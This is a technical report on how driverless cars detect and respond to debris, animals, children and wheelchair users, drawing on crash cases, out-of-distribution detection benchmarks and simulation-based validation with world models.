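Suppose driving over a metal plate does 100 units of harm. If another car is close behind, braking hard might do 20 units of expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if the object is more than 20% likely to be dangerous. Moving into an empty lane might do 0.5 units, so it is worthwhile if that likelihood is above 0.5%. Two cars with the same view of a dark shape may therefore be right to respond differently if the traffic around them differs.

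Steering takes less distance than stopping gently. If a car accelerates sideways at rate a for half the manoeuvre and then straightens up at the same rate, moving sideways by w metres takes

2√(w/a) seconds

At a comfortable sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a full lane change of 3.6 metres takes 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels 78 metres. Moving one metre sideways within the lane takes 41 metres of road. Either is a good option if the software detects the debris early and the space beside the car is free.

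Driving over an object with the wheels on either side requires a more precise measurement of its height. If the underbody is 15 centimetres above the road, the software has to distinguish an object 10 centimetres high from one 20 centimetres high. At 100 metres, lidar beams separated vertically by 0.1 degrees are about 17 centimetres apart, which is too far apart to distinguish the two reliably. The car may have to slow down before the software can determine whether the underbody will clear the object.

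Crash data from human drivers suggest that late swerves are dangerous. The AAA Foundation found that 11% of debris crashes happened after a driver tried to avoid an object, usually by swerving, but these crashes accounted for 49% of the deaths. They caused about seven times as many deaths per crash as those in which a vehicle hit debris lying in the road. The comparison exaggerates the danger of swerving because the data exclude drivers who swerved and hit nothing. Drivers may also swerve more often at high speed or for larger objects.

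NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a fault that could cause Waymo's cars to enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to the report, the software may have either failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Making a car avoid debris more readily could therefore send it somewhere more dangerous.

### The Tesla on a coast-to-coast drive

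In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out from southern California for Jacksonville, Florida, in a Model Y using Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This is a driver-assistance system that requires supervision, so the car was not driverless. About 60 miles in, the car ran over a metal object on a freeway and bounced into the air. CleanTechnica's *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip Comes With $22,000 Bill After 60 Miles* (2025) identifies the object as a ramp and gives the speed as 75 mph.

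The pair filmed the collision for their YouTube channel, Bearded Tesla Guy. According to Futurism's *Bumpy Road*, the passenger first said the object "looks like roadkill", but as they got closer it was obviously solid and man-made. The software did not appear to react, and the driver intervened only after the car had landed. Electrek reports that his hands were not on the steering wheel.

Carscoops reports that the car was travelling at 76 mph and that the object was clearly visible for eight seconds, long enough for the car to cover about 270 metres. Even with a one-second response, the car could have stopped within 227 metres by braking gently or 117 metres by braking hard. Mistaking the object for roadkill was understandable at first, but the driver could have slowed down while he worked out what it was.

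The Tesla's collision with the ramp in California differs from the Waymo freeway collisions in San Mateo and Mesa, where the debris moved into the lane. The ramp was already in the lane, and both the software and the driver had time to avoid it. The Tesla also had a human supervisor, but he was no more effective than the operator in Tempe. The Tesla driver was at least facing the ramp, which his passenger had pointed out, so inattention alone may not explain his delay. He may have been waiting for the software to respond.

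The collision broke a bracket on the car's anti-roll bar and damaged other suspension parts, according to Carscoops. The $22,000 bill in CleanTechnica's headline may overstate the damage. SlashGear's *This YouTuber's Cross-Country 'Self Driving' Road Trip Shows What You Shouldn't Do* reports that a service centre found a battery problem that existed before the collision.

Some evidence suggests that the software's failure was not isolated. Jalopnik cites a test by the car-review company Edmunds in which a 2026 Model Y did not avoid debris and the tester had to steer around it. In March 2026, Tesla announced that an owner, David Moss, had driven more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without intervening. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) mentions road signs, turns and charging stops but no debris. The trip shows that the supervised system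 could complete a long drive, but the car may never have encountered a solid object in its lane.

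## Experiments on detecting objects and people missing from the training data

Federal crash reports rarely show whether a car's software failed to detect an object or detected it and judged it harmless. Researchers can measure missed detections in controlled tests. They train perception software on a fixed list of categories, run it on road scenes that contain something outside the list, and measure how much of that object the software flags as unknown. They call such objects out-of-distribution because the training data contain few or no examples of them.

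### The test scenes

Lost and Found (2016) is a collection of photographs of small obstacles, such as lost cargo, on German roads. According to Yan and Elger, Fishyscapes (2019) combines images from Lost and Found with Cityscapes street scenes that have objects pasted onto them. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one set of images showing small hazards on the road, some at night or in bad weather, and another showing unusual objects anywhere in the scene. Its organisers do not release the test sets, which makes it harder for developers to tune their software to them.

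All three use photographs, but Spotting the Unexpected (STU), a benchmark from 2025, uses lidar. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72 drives recorded with a 128-beam lidar. Some of the unusual objects were already on the road, and the benchmark's creators placed others there, including buckets, chairs and surfboards. Developers can check their own scores on a validation set of 19 drives, and another 51 form a hidden test set.

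### Average precision and the false-positive rate

The software scores every lidar point, or every pixel of a photograph, for how unusual it seems. It then classes those that score above a threshold as anomalous and the rest as normal.

Average precision (AP) summarises performance over all thresholds. The points are ranked from most to least unusual. Each truly anomalous point is given the share of points ranked at or above it that are anomalous, and AP is the average of these shares. If two of ten points are anomalous and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the AP is 75%.

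The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of normal points that the software wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

A low FPR95 can still mean many false alarms, because nearly everything on a road is normal. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports that the 1,960 scans in STU's validation set contain 193.9 million lidar points, of which only 87,499, or about one in 2,200, are anomalous. Its method has an FPR95 of 10.6%, so catching 95% of the anomalous points means also flagging 20.55 million normal ones. Only 0.4% of the flagged points then belong to an unusual object.

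Scores on STU have risen quickly. The table compares an early baseline with the methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, and with those in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) and *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The last column converts FPR95 into the number of normal points wrongly flagged per scan, using an average of about 99,000 normal points per scan.

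| Method | AP on validation set | FPR95 | Normal points flagged per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (2025 baseline) | 6.9% | 37.3% | 36,900 |
| Mosco and colleagues | 27.5% | 34.9% | 34,500 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 35.7% | 10.6% | 10,500 |
| Li and colleagues | 74.2% | 1.4% | 1,400 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 90.0% | 0.08% | 80 |

Zhang and colleagues add camera images, and Jiang and colleagues use up to four earlier scans, whereas the previous best method, COVAL, had an AP of 89.0% from single scans.

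AP is calculated over points, and a large object nearby has far more of them than a small one in the distance, so an AP of 90% does not mean that the software finds nine objects out of ten. Jiang and colleagues also counted whole objects, treating one as found only if the points the software grouped together overlapped enough with the labelled points. By this measure, the software found 66% of the objects, reporting 1,531 real ones and 331 false ones.

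Validation scores can also overstate performance, because developers compare versions of their software on the same 19 drives. The AP of Li and colleagues' method fell from 74.2% on the validation set to 61.3% on the hidden test set, and the share of objects it found fell from 50% to 26%. The score of 90% comes from the validation set, so performance on new roads may well be lower.

### From errors per scan to needless braking

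Suppose a lidar scans ten times a second, and in one scan out of 1,000 the software reports an obstacle in the car's lane that isn't there. The software would then produce a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, or 36 an hour. A car that braked hard for each one would endanger the vehicles behind it.

The software could brake only after detecting an obstacle in three scans in a row. This would prevent some false alarms, but a manhole cover that resembles an obstacle in one scan will probably resemble one in the next. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in a billion scans, or once in 28,000 hours. If instead a tenth of the 36 false alarms an hour come in runs of six, the car still brakes needlessly about once every 100 minutes. Waiting for the third scan also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres.

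At ten scans a second, limiting needless stops to one in 1,000 hours requires no more than one false alarm in 36 million scans, after all filtering. The STU validation set is far too small to test this, because its 1,960 scans cover just over three minutes of driving. Even if a detector produced no false alarms on the set, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 650 scans.

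Jiang and colleagues report 331 false objects, about one for every six scans. Many would lie outside the car's lane, and tracking would remove others. Even so, the software would have to filter out nearly all of them before a car could brake for every unknown object it reports.

### Low confidence

Treating a pixel as unknown when its highest class probability is low works poorly on real obstacles. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) reports an average precision of 15.7% for this simple rule on SegmentMeIfYouCan's road obstacles.

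Varghese and colleagues instead measure how confident a model is that each pixel belongs to the road. They use SAM 2, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever region a user points to. Their software marks three points near the bottom of the image as road and two near the top as not road, and draws a box around the lower 70%. SAM 2 gives each pixel a number ℓ, which is high if the pixel probably belongs to the road. The anomaly score is

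1 − 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ))

A pixel with ℓ = 3 scores 0.05, and one with ℓ = −2 scores 0.88. The software groups neighbouring pixels that score above 0.5 into candidate objects and discards very small ones. It then estimates the depth of each candidate and of the road immediately around it. It discards candidates that are level with the road, such as manhole covers, and keeps those that rise above it, such as boxes.

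This method needs no training on driving scenes or unusual objects. It reached an AP of 51.3% and an FPR95 of 3.8% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's road obstacles, and an AP of 71.5% and an FPR95 of 3.2% on Lost and Found. But its accuracy depends heavily on where the software places the points. With only one point and no box, the AP on Lost and Found was 4.5%. An obstacle just ahead of the car could cover a point that the software treats as road.

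The depth check can also discard flat debris. Varghese and colleagues argue that flat objects are usually less dangerous, though a metal plate can still puncture a tyre. The method does badly away from the road, with an AP of 14.6% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's set of objects anywhere in the scene, about half that of the simple confidence method.

Moving objects caused the most trouble. The researchers tested the method on 44 videos of dogs, rolling balls, skateboards and similar objects. It flagged many of the right pixels, with an average precision (AP) of 74%, but its tracker made more errors than there were labelled objects. When the tracker matched an object, its estimate of the object's position was off by an average of 408 pixels, compared with 4 to 17 for the three most precise methods. The researchers describe the tracker as preliminary. A car that relied on this method would detect many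 of the dogs but have no usable tracking history for predicting where they were going.

### Training on synthetic objects

Software that draws a box around each object, instead of scoring every pixel, can miss an unknown object without any sign of uncertainty. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that anything without a label counts as background during training. The detector therefore learns to ignore it.

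To address this, the researchers added an "unknown" category and filled it with synthetic examples. ChatGPT supplied a list of objects that would be unusual in a street, including household items and animals. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, added these to real street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a known object. Sometimes it produced the wrong object, such as another car instead of a penguin. A second model, Grounding DINO, checked which of the two was present and corrected the label and bounding box. The main training set contained 15,604 synthetic objects in 10,702 images.

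The detector learned to find real obstacles from these pictures. It found 474 of the 557 road obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan, or 85%, compared with 142 for a detector trained only on the known categories. It also reported 471 false objects, so about half its detections were wrong. It found 65% of the obstacles in Lost and Found and reported two false objects for every real one. Its accuracy on the known categories fell slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6%.

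The method was less successful with large groups of animals, such as a flock of sheep, perhaps because the training images contained at most three synthetic objects each. On a set of web images that includes such scenes, it found 57% of the objects. The detector without synthetic training found 61%, but it also made more than five times as many false detections.

Li and colleagues made synthetic objects for lidar by raising patches of the scanned road into irregular lumps. They also tried training on real objects that the original categories left out, mainly bins, parking meters and lamps. Training on the real objects alone gave an AP of 2.1% on STU's validation set, probably because they were so alike that the software memorised them instead of learning what unusual objects have in common. Training on the synthetic lumps alone gave 67.1%, and training on both gave 74.2%, provided that the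 software treated the real objects as uncertain examples.

Good results on synthetic images may not carry over to real ones. According to Yan and Elger, Mask2Anomaly, a method trained with pasted objects, has an average precision of 95% on Fishyscapes' images with pasted objects but 69% on its photographs of real obstacles.

### Comparing lidar points with known classes

A neural network converts each lidar point into a long list of numbers, called features, that describe the point and its surroundings. Points on cars tend to have similar features, as do points on walls. Mosco and colleagues train a network to learn the typical features of each known class, then flag points whose features don't fit any class. They don't use real unusual objects in training.

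Because normal points vary too, this method flags 67.5 million of them at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous points. Zhang and colleagues found that 65.5 million of those lay on the road surface. Mosco and colleagues report that uncertainty remains at the boundary between road and pavement, at long range and in classes with few training examples.

Zhang and colleagues' software looks up matching details in eight camera images before it scores each point. The images can change a point's features by at most 10%. Without this limit, the AP fell from 35.7% to 18.4% because the image details outweighed the lidar measurements. Further training of the lidar network alone reduced the number of normal points flagged from 67.5 million to 24.9 million, and adding the images reduced it to 20.55 million. The images contributed more to the AP, raising it from 30.0% to 35.7%.

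Jiang and colleagues use a related idea. Their network tries to rebuild each point's features from patterns it has learned in normal scenes. It can rebuild the features of ordinary road fairly accurately, but tends to make larger errors on a surfboard. If r is the list of errors for one point, the anomaly score is

s = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

where μ is the average error on normal points and Σ is their covariance, which records how much each error varies and which errors tend to occur together. (The researchers also add a small correction to Σ.)

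The covariance matters because a combination of errors can be unusual even when each error is ordinary. Suppose two errors each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A point with errors of 1 and −1 scores 20, compared with about 1 for a point with errors of 1 and 1, although its errors are no larger.

Using the covariance raised the AP from 68.9% to 76.1%, and adding earlier scans raised it to 83.6%. The full system also includes a classifier trained on synthetic objects, which raised the AP to 90.0%. But both parts can miss unusual objects whose features resemble those of normal objects. When the researchers trained the two parts separately and let each flag 0.1% of the background, neither flagged any point on 429 of the labelled objects.

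### Matching objects to descriptions

Some models learn from captioned images to place pictures and text in a shared space of features, where a picture of a dog lies close to the words "a dog". *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) applies the text encoder of one such model, CLIP, to lidar. A standard detector draws boxes around objects, then a small added network learns to convert each known object's features into those of a matching sentence, such as "This object is a pedestrian."

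On the road, the software compares each new object with the sentences for the known classes. It measures the angle between the object's list of features and each sentence's list, then multiplies the best match by the overall strength of the object's features. A low result means that no sentence fits, so the software treats the object as unknown. It can do this without a description of the object.

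The researchers tested this on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes, using nine classes that the detector had not learned. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known objects, 37% of the unknown ones also passed as known, compared with 45% when the software used only the classifier's highest probability. These rates are the share of unknown objects mistaken for known ones, so they are not comparable with the FPR95 scores above, which are the share of normal points mistaken for unknown ones.

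The software is also limited to objects that the detector has already drawn a box around. If the detector misses a deer completely, the software has nothing to compare with the sentences.

### Gaps in the road surface

A solid object hides the road behind it. Yan and Elger use this to search for obstacles without any new training. An existing network marks the road pixels, and the software traces the outline of this area and fills it in. Any part of the filled shape that the network did not mark as road may contain an obstacle.

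Most gaps on a busy street contain ordinary cars or people. The software therefore cuts out each gap and uses CLIP to compare it with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes categories and a few general phrases for unexpected objects. If CLIP's confidence that the gap contains something from a known category is above 80%, the software does not mark the gap as an anomaly. Otherwise, it gives the gap a high anomaly score.

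On Fishyscapes' photographs of real obstacles, the method reached an AP of 75.0%, the highest in Yan and Elger's comparison, with an FPR95 of 11.2%. A method trained on pasted objects had a lower AP, 70.6%, but also a lower FPR95, 2.5%. The better choice depends on whether the car needs a few reliable warnings or has to catch almost everything. The validation set contains 100 images, so a handful of difficult scenes could change the ranking.

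The method can fail at each step. It finds no gap if the network labels the obstacle as road, and Li and colleagues show a lidar model labelling an armchair this way. An object at the edge of the road may fall outside the filled outline. If CLIP recognises a gap as a person, the software does not mark it as an anomaly, even if no other part of the software, including the main network, has detected the person.

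### A bicycle robot and 200 training images

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) show how badly standard networks can perform with little training. Their robot rides mountain-bike trails and must identify ground it can ride over. They trained its perception software and two standard networks on 200 Cityscapes images, then tested all three on unfamiliar obstacles in 1,111 Lost and Found images.

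The two standard networks, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer-B0, labelled 60% and 69% of the obstacle pixels as drivable, respectively. The robot's own software, which uses a large pretrained vision model and trains only a small network on top, labelled 35% as drivable. The standard networks were also overconfident. Catching 95% of their errors by rejecting low-confidence pixels would have required a confidence threshold of 100%, which is unusable. The robot's software needed a threshold of 72%.

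These numbers do not measure the performance of a commercial driverless car. The researchers used a small network, SegFormer-B0, and only 200 of Cityscapes' 2,975 training images. The test used single photographs, without lidar to measure an obstacle's height or earlier frames to confirm that the obstacle was there. It also counted pixels, so a network that labelled half of a crate as road would score badly even if the other half was enough to make a car stop. A fairer test of a commercial system would run its full software on the same obstacles, but companies do not publish such results.

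### Children and wheelchair users

Some groups of people can also be rare in training data. The labels published for nuScenes include about 208,000 boxes around adults, but only about 2,100 around children and 500 around people in wheelchairs. The same person can be boxed in many successive frames, so the number of individuals is much smaller.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues (2025) ran eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 street images and labelled the people in them by age, sex and skin tone. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

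Rarity in the training data may not be the only reason detectors miss children. A child 1.1 metres tall at 30 metres appears as small in an image as a 1.75-metre adult at 48 metres, and a parked car can hide the child completely. More training examples would not make the child any larger in the image. The study tested research detectors on camera images, so it doesn't show how often a car with several lidars would miss a child. Still, its results are a good reason for companies to report detection rates for children separately, since children are such a small group that the average for all pedestrians can be high even when the rate for children is low.

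There is less evidence about wheelchair users. Kösel and colleagues treated nine classes as unknown, including wheelchair users, animals, debris and strollers, but they report one score for all nine, which does not show how many wheelchair users the software mistook for something else. The type of mistake would also matter, because a car that classifies a wheelchair user as a pedestrian will probably drive cautiously, while one that classifies them as a traffic barrier may predict that they will stay still.

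In *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better* (2018), Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, describes testing driving models in simulated intersections. She used a recording of a friend who moves her wheelchair backward by pushing with her feet. All the models drove on and would have hit her. The developers said the models were immature and needed more data on people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus tested the improved models, they still hit her friend in the simulation, with greater confidence than before.

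She suspects that the models had learned from typical wheelchair users, who move forward. Her account is an anecdote about early models, without published data, but the explanation is plausible. If she is right, a correct label made the prediction worse, as with the articulated bus in San Francisco.

A calculation shows when the label would outweigh the measured movement. Suppose 99% of wheelchair users move forward and 1% move backward, all at 1 metre per second. The software tracks one for half a second and measures a movement of half a metre backward. If its measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, this result is about 270,000 times more likely for someone moving backward than for someone moving forward, so the software should conclude that she is moving backward. With an error of 0.5 metres, the result is only 7 times more likely, and the software would still calculate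 odds of 13 to 1 that she is moving forward. A longer tracking history or better sensors would correct this, but a model that gives too little weight to measured movement could remain wrong even with both.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car could avoid many of these errors by detecting any solid object, even one it cannot identify. Aurora's trucks do this for sensor returns that match no known category. Lidar pulses reflect off a child or a wheelchair as they do off a car, so the software needs no labelled examples of children or wheelchairs and would not learn to treat them as background.

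This approach works best for objects that stand well above the road. Low ones are harder to detect because the software must set a minimum height for obstacles. A high minimum misses planks, but a low one causes false alarms from bumps and slopes. Spray and exhaust also reflect laser pulses, so the software has to learn which returns come from something solid. It may also group the points from a child and an adult holding hands into one object until the child lets go and runs.

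Predicting how an unknown object will move is the bigger problem. Uber's software in 2018 assumed that unknown objects would stay still, which was unsafe. Assuming that they might move in any direction at any moment is safe but impractical. A car at 20 mph that takes one second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 2.3 seconds to stop. In that time a dog running at 6 metres per second covers almost 14 metres, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 3. If the car allowed for a running dog every time it detected an unknown object, it would have to slow down for every stationary bin and parcel within 14 metres of its path.

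The car's software therefore has to estimate what an object can do, even if it cannot classify the object. Size and measured speed help, and an object that has moved by itself is likely to do so again. That rule would have helped with the delivery robot in Los Angeles, which stopped and then set off again. It would not help with a dog that has been lying at the kerb since the car first detected it. To allow for the dog getting up, the software has to recognise at least that it is an animal.

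## Simulating animals, debris and unusual road users before deployment

Detector benchmarks measure whether software finds an unusual object, but not whether the car then brakes in time. To test braking before deployment, developers can replay recorded drives with changes, stage scenes on closed tracks, or generate scenes with a world model, an AI model that predicts what the sensors would record as the car moves and its surroundings respond.

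### How often a fleet meets a rare hazard

Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, a hazard that a car encounters once in 10 million miles would have come up about 27 times. One that a car encounters once in a billion miles would have had a 24% chance of coming up at all.

However, there are many kinds of rare hazard. If there were 1,000 kinds, and a car encountered each one once in a billion miles on average, Waymo's fleet would have met about 271 such hazards, and about 237 of them would have been of a kind it had not met before.

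Recording rare scenes on real roads takes many hours of driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset from Waymo, contains 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours in all, of difficult situations with a frequency of less than 0.03%. If that is their combined share of driving time, Waymo needed more than 40,000 hours of driving to find them.

A few successful encounters also prove little. If the software fails in a share p of encounters, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

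p ≈ 3/n

A fleet that handled all 27 encounters safely could still have a failure rate of up to about 11%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters without a failure. At one encounter per 10 million miles, that is 30 billion miles, or about 110 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven.

A simulator can include a hazard, such as an animal or debris, in every run. *M4World* (2026) describes a world model that generates six camera views and matching lidar data at 2.3 frames per second on eight data-centre processors. At that speed, generating 3,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long with ten frames per second, would take about three days.

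But the formula then applies only to encounters the simulator can produce. If one real deer in 20 behaves in a way that no simulated deer does, the software could fail every time it meets such a deer, and no number of simulated runs would reveal the failure.

### Replaying a recorded drive with changes

The simplest simulation feeds the sensor data from an old drive to new software, as Uber did after the crash in Tempe. Developers can also edit the recording, for example by adding a dog. But the recorded traffic does not respond to the new software. If the simulated car brakes at 3 metres per second squared for three seconds, it ends up 13.5 metres behind the real car's recorded position, so a vehicle recorded 10 metres behind the real car would drive through it.

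Open-loop simulation replays a recorded drive without changing it in response to the software's commands, which is why Waymo considers it insufficient. A closed-loop simulator moves the car as the software commands, makes other road users react, and generates new sensor data for the car's new position.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared open-loop and closed-loop simulation results for how often a car at an intersection came within a second of a collision. The correlation was only about 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because both results came from simulation, the comparison doesn't show which was closer to reality.

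Closed-loop simulation also needs sensor data from places where the real car never drove. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, rebuilds a scene from many small coloured blobs fitted to the recorded images. It has no information about surfaces the cameras did not record, so the images deteriorate if the simulated car strays too far from the original route, as it might when swerving around a plank.

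### Staging scenes on a closed track

Tests on a closed track use the real sensors, brakes and tyres. The investigation of the Tempe crash, for example, used Thatcham's dummy with a bicycle. But a dummy follows a set path, and it would be irresponsible to send live dogs in front of a moving truck. Raquel Urtasun, chief executive of the driverless truck developer Waabi, says recreating dangerous scenes is ethically problematic and often practically impossible (Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*).

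Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a real truck driving on an empty track while a simulator alters its lidar and camera data to add virtual objects. The company can create thousands of tests this way, according to FreightWaves' *Waabi introduces mixed reality testing system for autonomous truck safety*.

If a real truck brakes for a virtual deer, the truck's actual weight and brakes determine where it stops. However, the simulator generates the deer's appearance and movements, so the test cannot show whether the sensors would detect a real deer.

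### Waymo's world model

Waymo announced its world model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo (2026) argues that this training lets it simulate things its cars have never recorded, whereas most simulators in the industry are trained only on data from a company's own drives.

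Ordinary video contains no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to turn what it had learned from flat images into three-dimensional point clouds that match those from Waymo's lidars. The model can then generate both camera and lidar data for the same scene. Waymo does not explain this training in detail.

Engineers can control a simulation by changing the car's route or speed, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing the scene in words, including the weather and time of day. Waymo's model can also convert a video from a phone or dashcam into a simulation with lidar data. Waymo considers these its most realistic simulations because they start from real footage, but the model has to estimate distances because the camera did not measure them.

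Waymo showed simulated scenes with an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Other scenes included a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can use the furniture scene to test whether the software keeps its distance before anything falls, as the suitcase and the hand truck did in front of Waymo cars.

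The animals in Waymo's published scenes are less useful. More than half of the animals in the federal crash reports were apparently dogs or cats, and Waymo showed neither. Small animals are also harder to detect than an elephant. Waymo may well simulate them regularly, but the published scenes don't show how its software handles them.

Other developers generate similar scenes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows tigers and horses on the road. *M4World* replaces a common object in the first frame with a rare one, and the model applies the change to the other camera views and later frames.

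Google DeepMind has since released a successor to Genie 3. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists advanced physics and natural human motion among the model's features. These could make simulated road users behave more realistically, but better video alone does not make the lidar data more accurate.

### Does simulated driving predict real driving?

Waymo has not published figures on how well results in its world model predict results on the road. It told Axios that internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date" (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026). According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says its early studies found that tests in its GAIA-3 model closely matched real driving.

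Waabi has published a measurement. It recreates a real drive in its simulator, runs the same software in both, and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi's simulator scored 99.7% in a comparison of individual simulated and real drives. This is a good method, because matching totals can hide different errors. In Urtasun's example, a truck might brake hard for imaginary pedestrians in the simulator and equally often for scraps of tyre on the road.

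The score is less informative about animals and debris. The five drives that Urtasun presents involve lane changes, merging traffic and an exit ramp. Urtasun also does not specify what the distances are relative to. If they are relative to the length of the drive, a score of 99.7% on a 300-metre drive allows an average error of 0.9 metres. An error of that size hardly matters in a lane change, but it can determine whether a car hits a dog.

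Luo and colleagues provide the best published evidence that simulation can predict real driving. They paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated versions and added 781 drives that they ran only in simulation. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995. Their method corrects the average from the real drives using the simulated ones. With n paired drives, k simulated drives and a correlation of ρ, it can reduce the variance of the estimate by a share of up to

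ρ²k/(n + k)

Here that is 84%, and the researchers measured 83%. The 138 real drives, combined with the simulator, therefore gave an average as precise as 807 real drives would have given alone.

A simulator that works well for one task may work poorly for another. When Luo and colleagues tested a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and the simulated runs were almost useless until they trained another model to correct them. Developers therefore have to measure the correlation for each kind of encounter. For a hazard that a car meets once in 10 million miles, though, collecting 138 real examples would take 1.38 billion miles, about five times Waymo's total. Luo and colleagues caution that their method estimates average performance and may not capture rare, dangerous failures.

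Tests of published world models have been less encouraging. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) ran perception software trained on real data in generated scenes, and its accuracy could drop by 30–50% even in scenes that looked good. When driving software controlled a car in these worlds, the car collided with something or drifted off the road in almost all of them. The results show that convincing images are not enough to make a simulation reliable, though the tests did not include Waymo's model, which may be much better.

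### What a convincing scene can get wrong

A simulated animal has to react to the car as a real one would. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph when a deer steps into its path 30 metres ahead. If every simulated deer keeps going and leaves the path within a second, software that never slows the car will pass every test. A real deer may freeze in the lane. If the software waits one second to see whether the deer will leave, and then takes half a second to start braking, the car hits it at about 14 mph. If the software had responded at once, the car would have stopped about 10 metres short of the deer.

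When developers train and test driving software in the same simulator, the software can learn to rely on the simulator's errors, and the tests may not reveal it. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, give the example of a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. Software that practises there could pick up the habit of speeding on wet roads, and a test in the same world model would not expose the problem.

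The simulated sensor data can also be wrong. Waymo's model must have learned about lidar mainly from Waymo's own recordings, which contain many cars and pedestrians but presumably no elephants. It therefore has to extrapolate how a laser pulse reflects from an unfamiliar surface. Fur can scatter a pulse and return some of the light from below its outer surface, while a thin plastic sheet may let part of the pulse through.

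Narrow objects cause a related problem. If a lidar beam is 10 centimetres wide when it reaches a dog's leg 3 centimetres wide, only about 38% of the light hits the leg, and the rest continues to whatever is behind it. A real lidar may then register a weak echo, two echoes or none. If the simulator returns a clean point every time, the simulated dog is easier to detect than a real one.

Simulating a bystander such as the woman who crouched beside the Waymo in San Francisco is harder still. An engineer could easily ask for a crouching person, but her behaviour is only informative if the simulator keeps a cat under the car while no sensor can detect it, makes her respond to the cat, and registers a collision if the car drives off. A model that only generates sensor data could lose the cat once it is out of view. An engineer must also first think of the scene or find it in a recording.

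An accurate simulated scene is useful only if the developer judges the car's response correctly. The scenes Waymo showed in February included a flooded cul-de-sac. About ten weeks later, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed.

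The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) describes the interim remedy as tighter weather restrictions and updated maps. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had simulated a flood on a faster road. If it had, either the simulated car behaved differently from the real one or the company accepted slowing down as adequate.

### Cubes instead of named objects

Developers can avoid listing every possible hazard by testing with generic shapes. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) put virtual cubes in the path of a shunting locomotive in a simulated rail yard in Munich. They increased the cubes' edge length from 0.5 to 3 metres in half-metre steps. Because the test used a locomotive, the results do not measure the performance of any driverless car.

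The locomotive's software grouped nearby lidar points into objects and checked whether any were on its track, without classifying them. Schäfer and Cichon ran each of eight versions of the scene once with each of six sizes of cube and once without a cube, for a total of 56 runs. The software generally detected cubes smaller than 2 metres but missed most of the larger ones, because its default settings did not group their points into an object. A cube with 3-metre edges is about as big as a freight wagon. A developer who assumed small objects were harder to detect might never have looked for this fault.

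In some test runs, the locomotive also stopped needlessly for a cube on the neighbouring track, because its map used only 27 points for 1.5 kilometres of track. If the points were evenly spaced, they were about 58 metres apart. On a curve with a radius of 200 metres, a straight line between two such points deviates from the rails by up to 2 metres.

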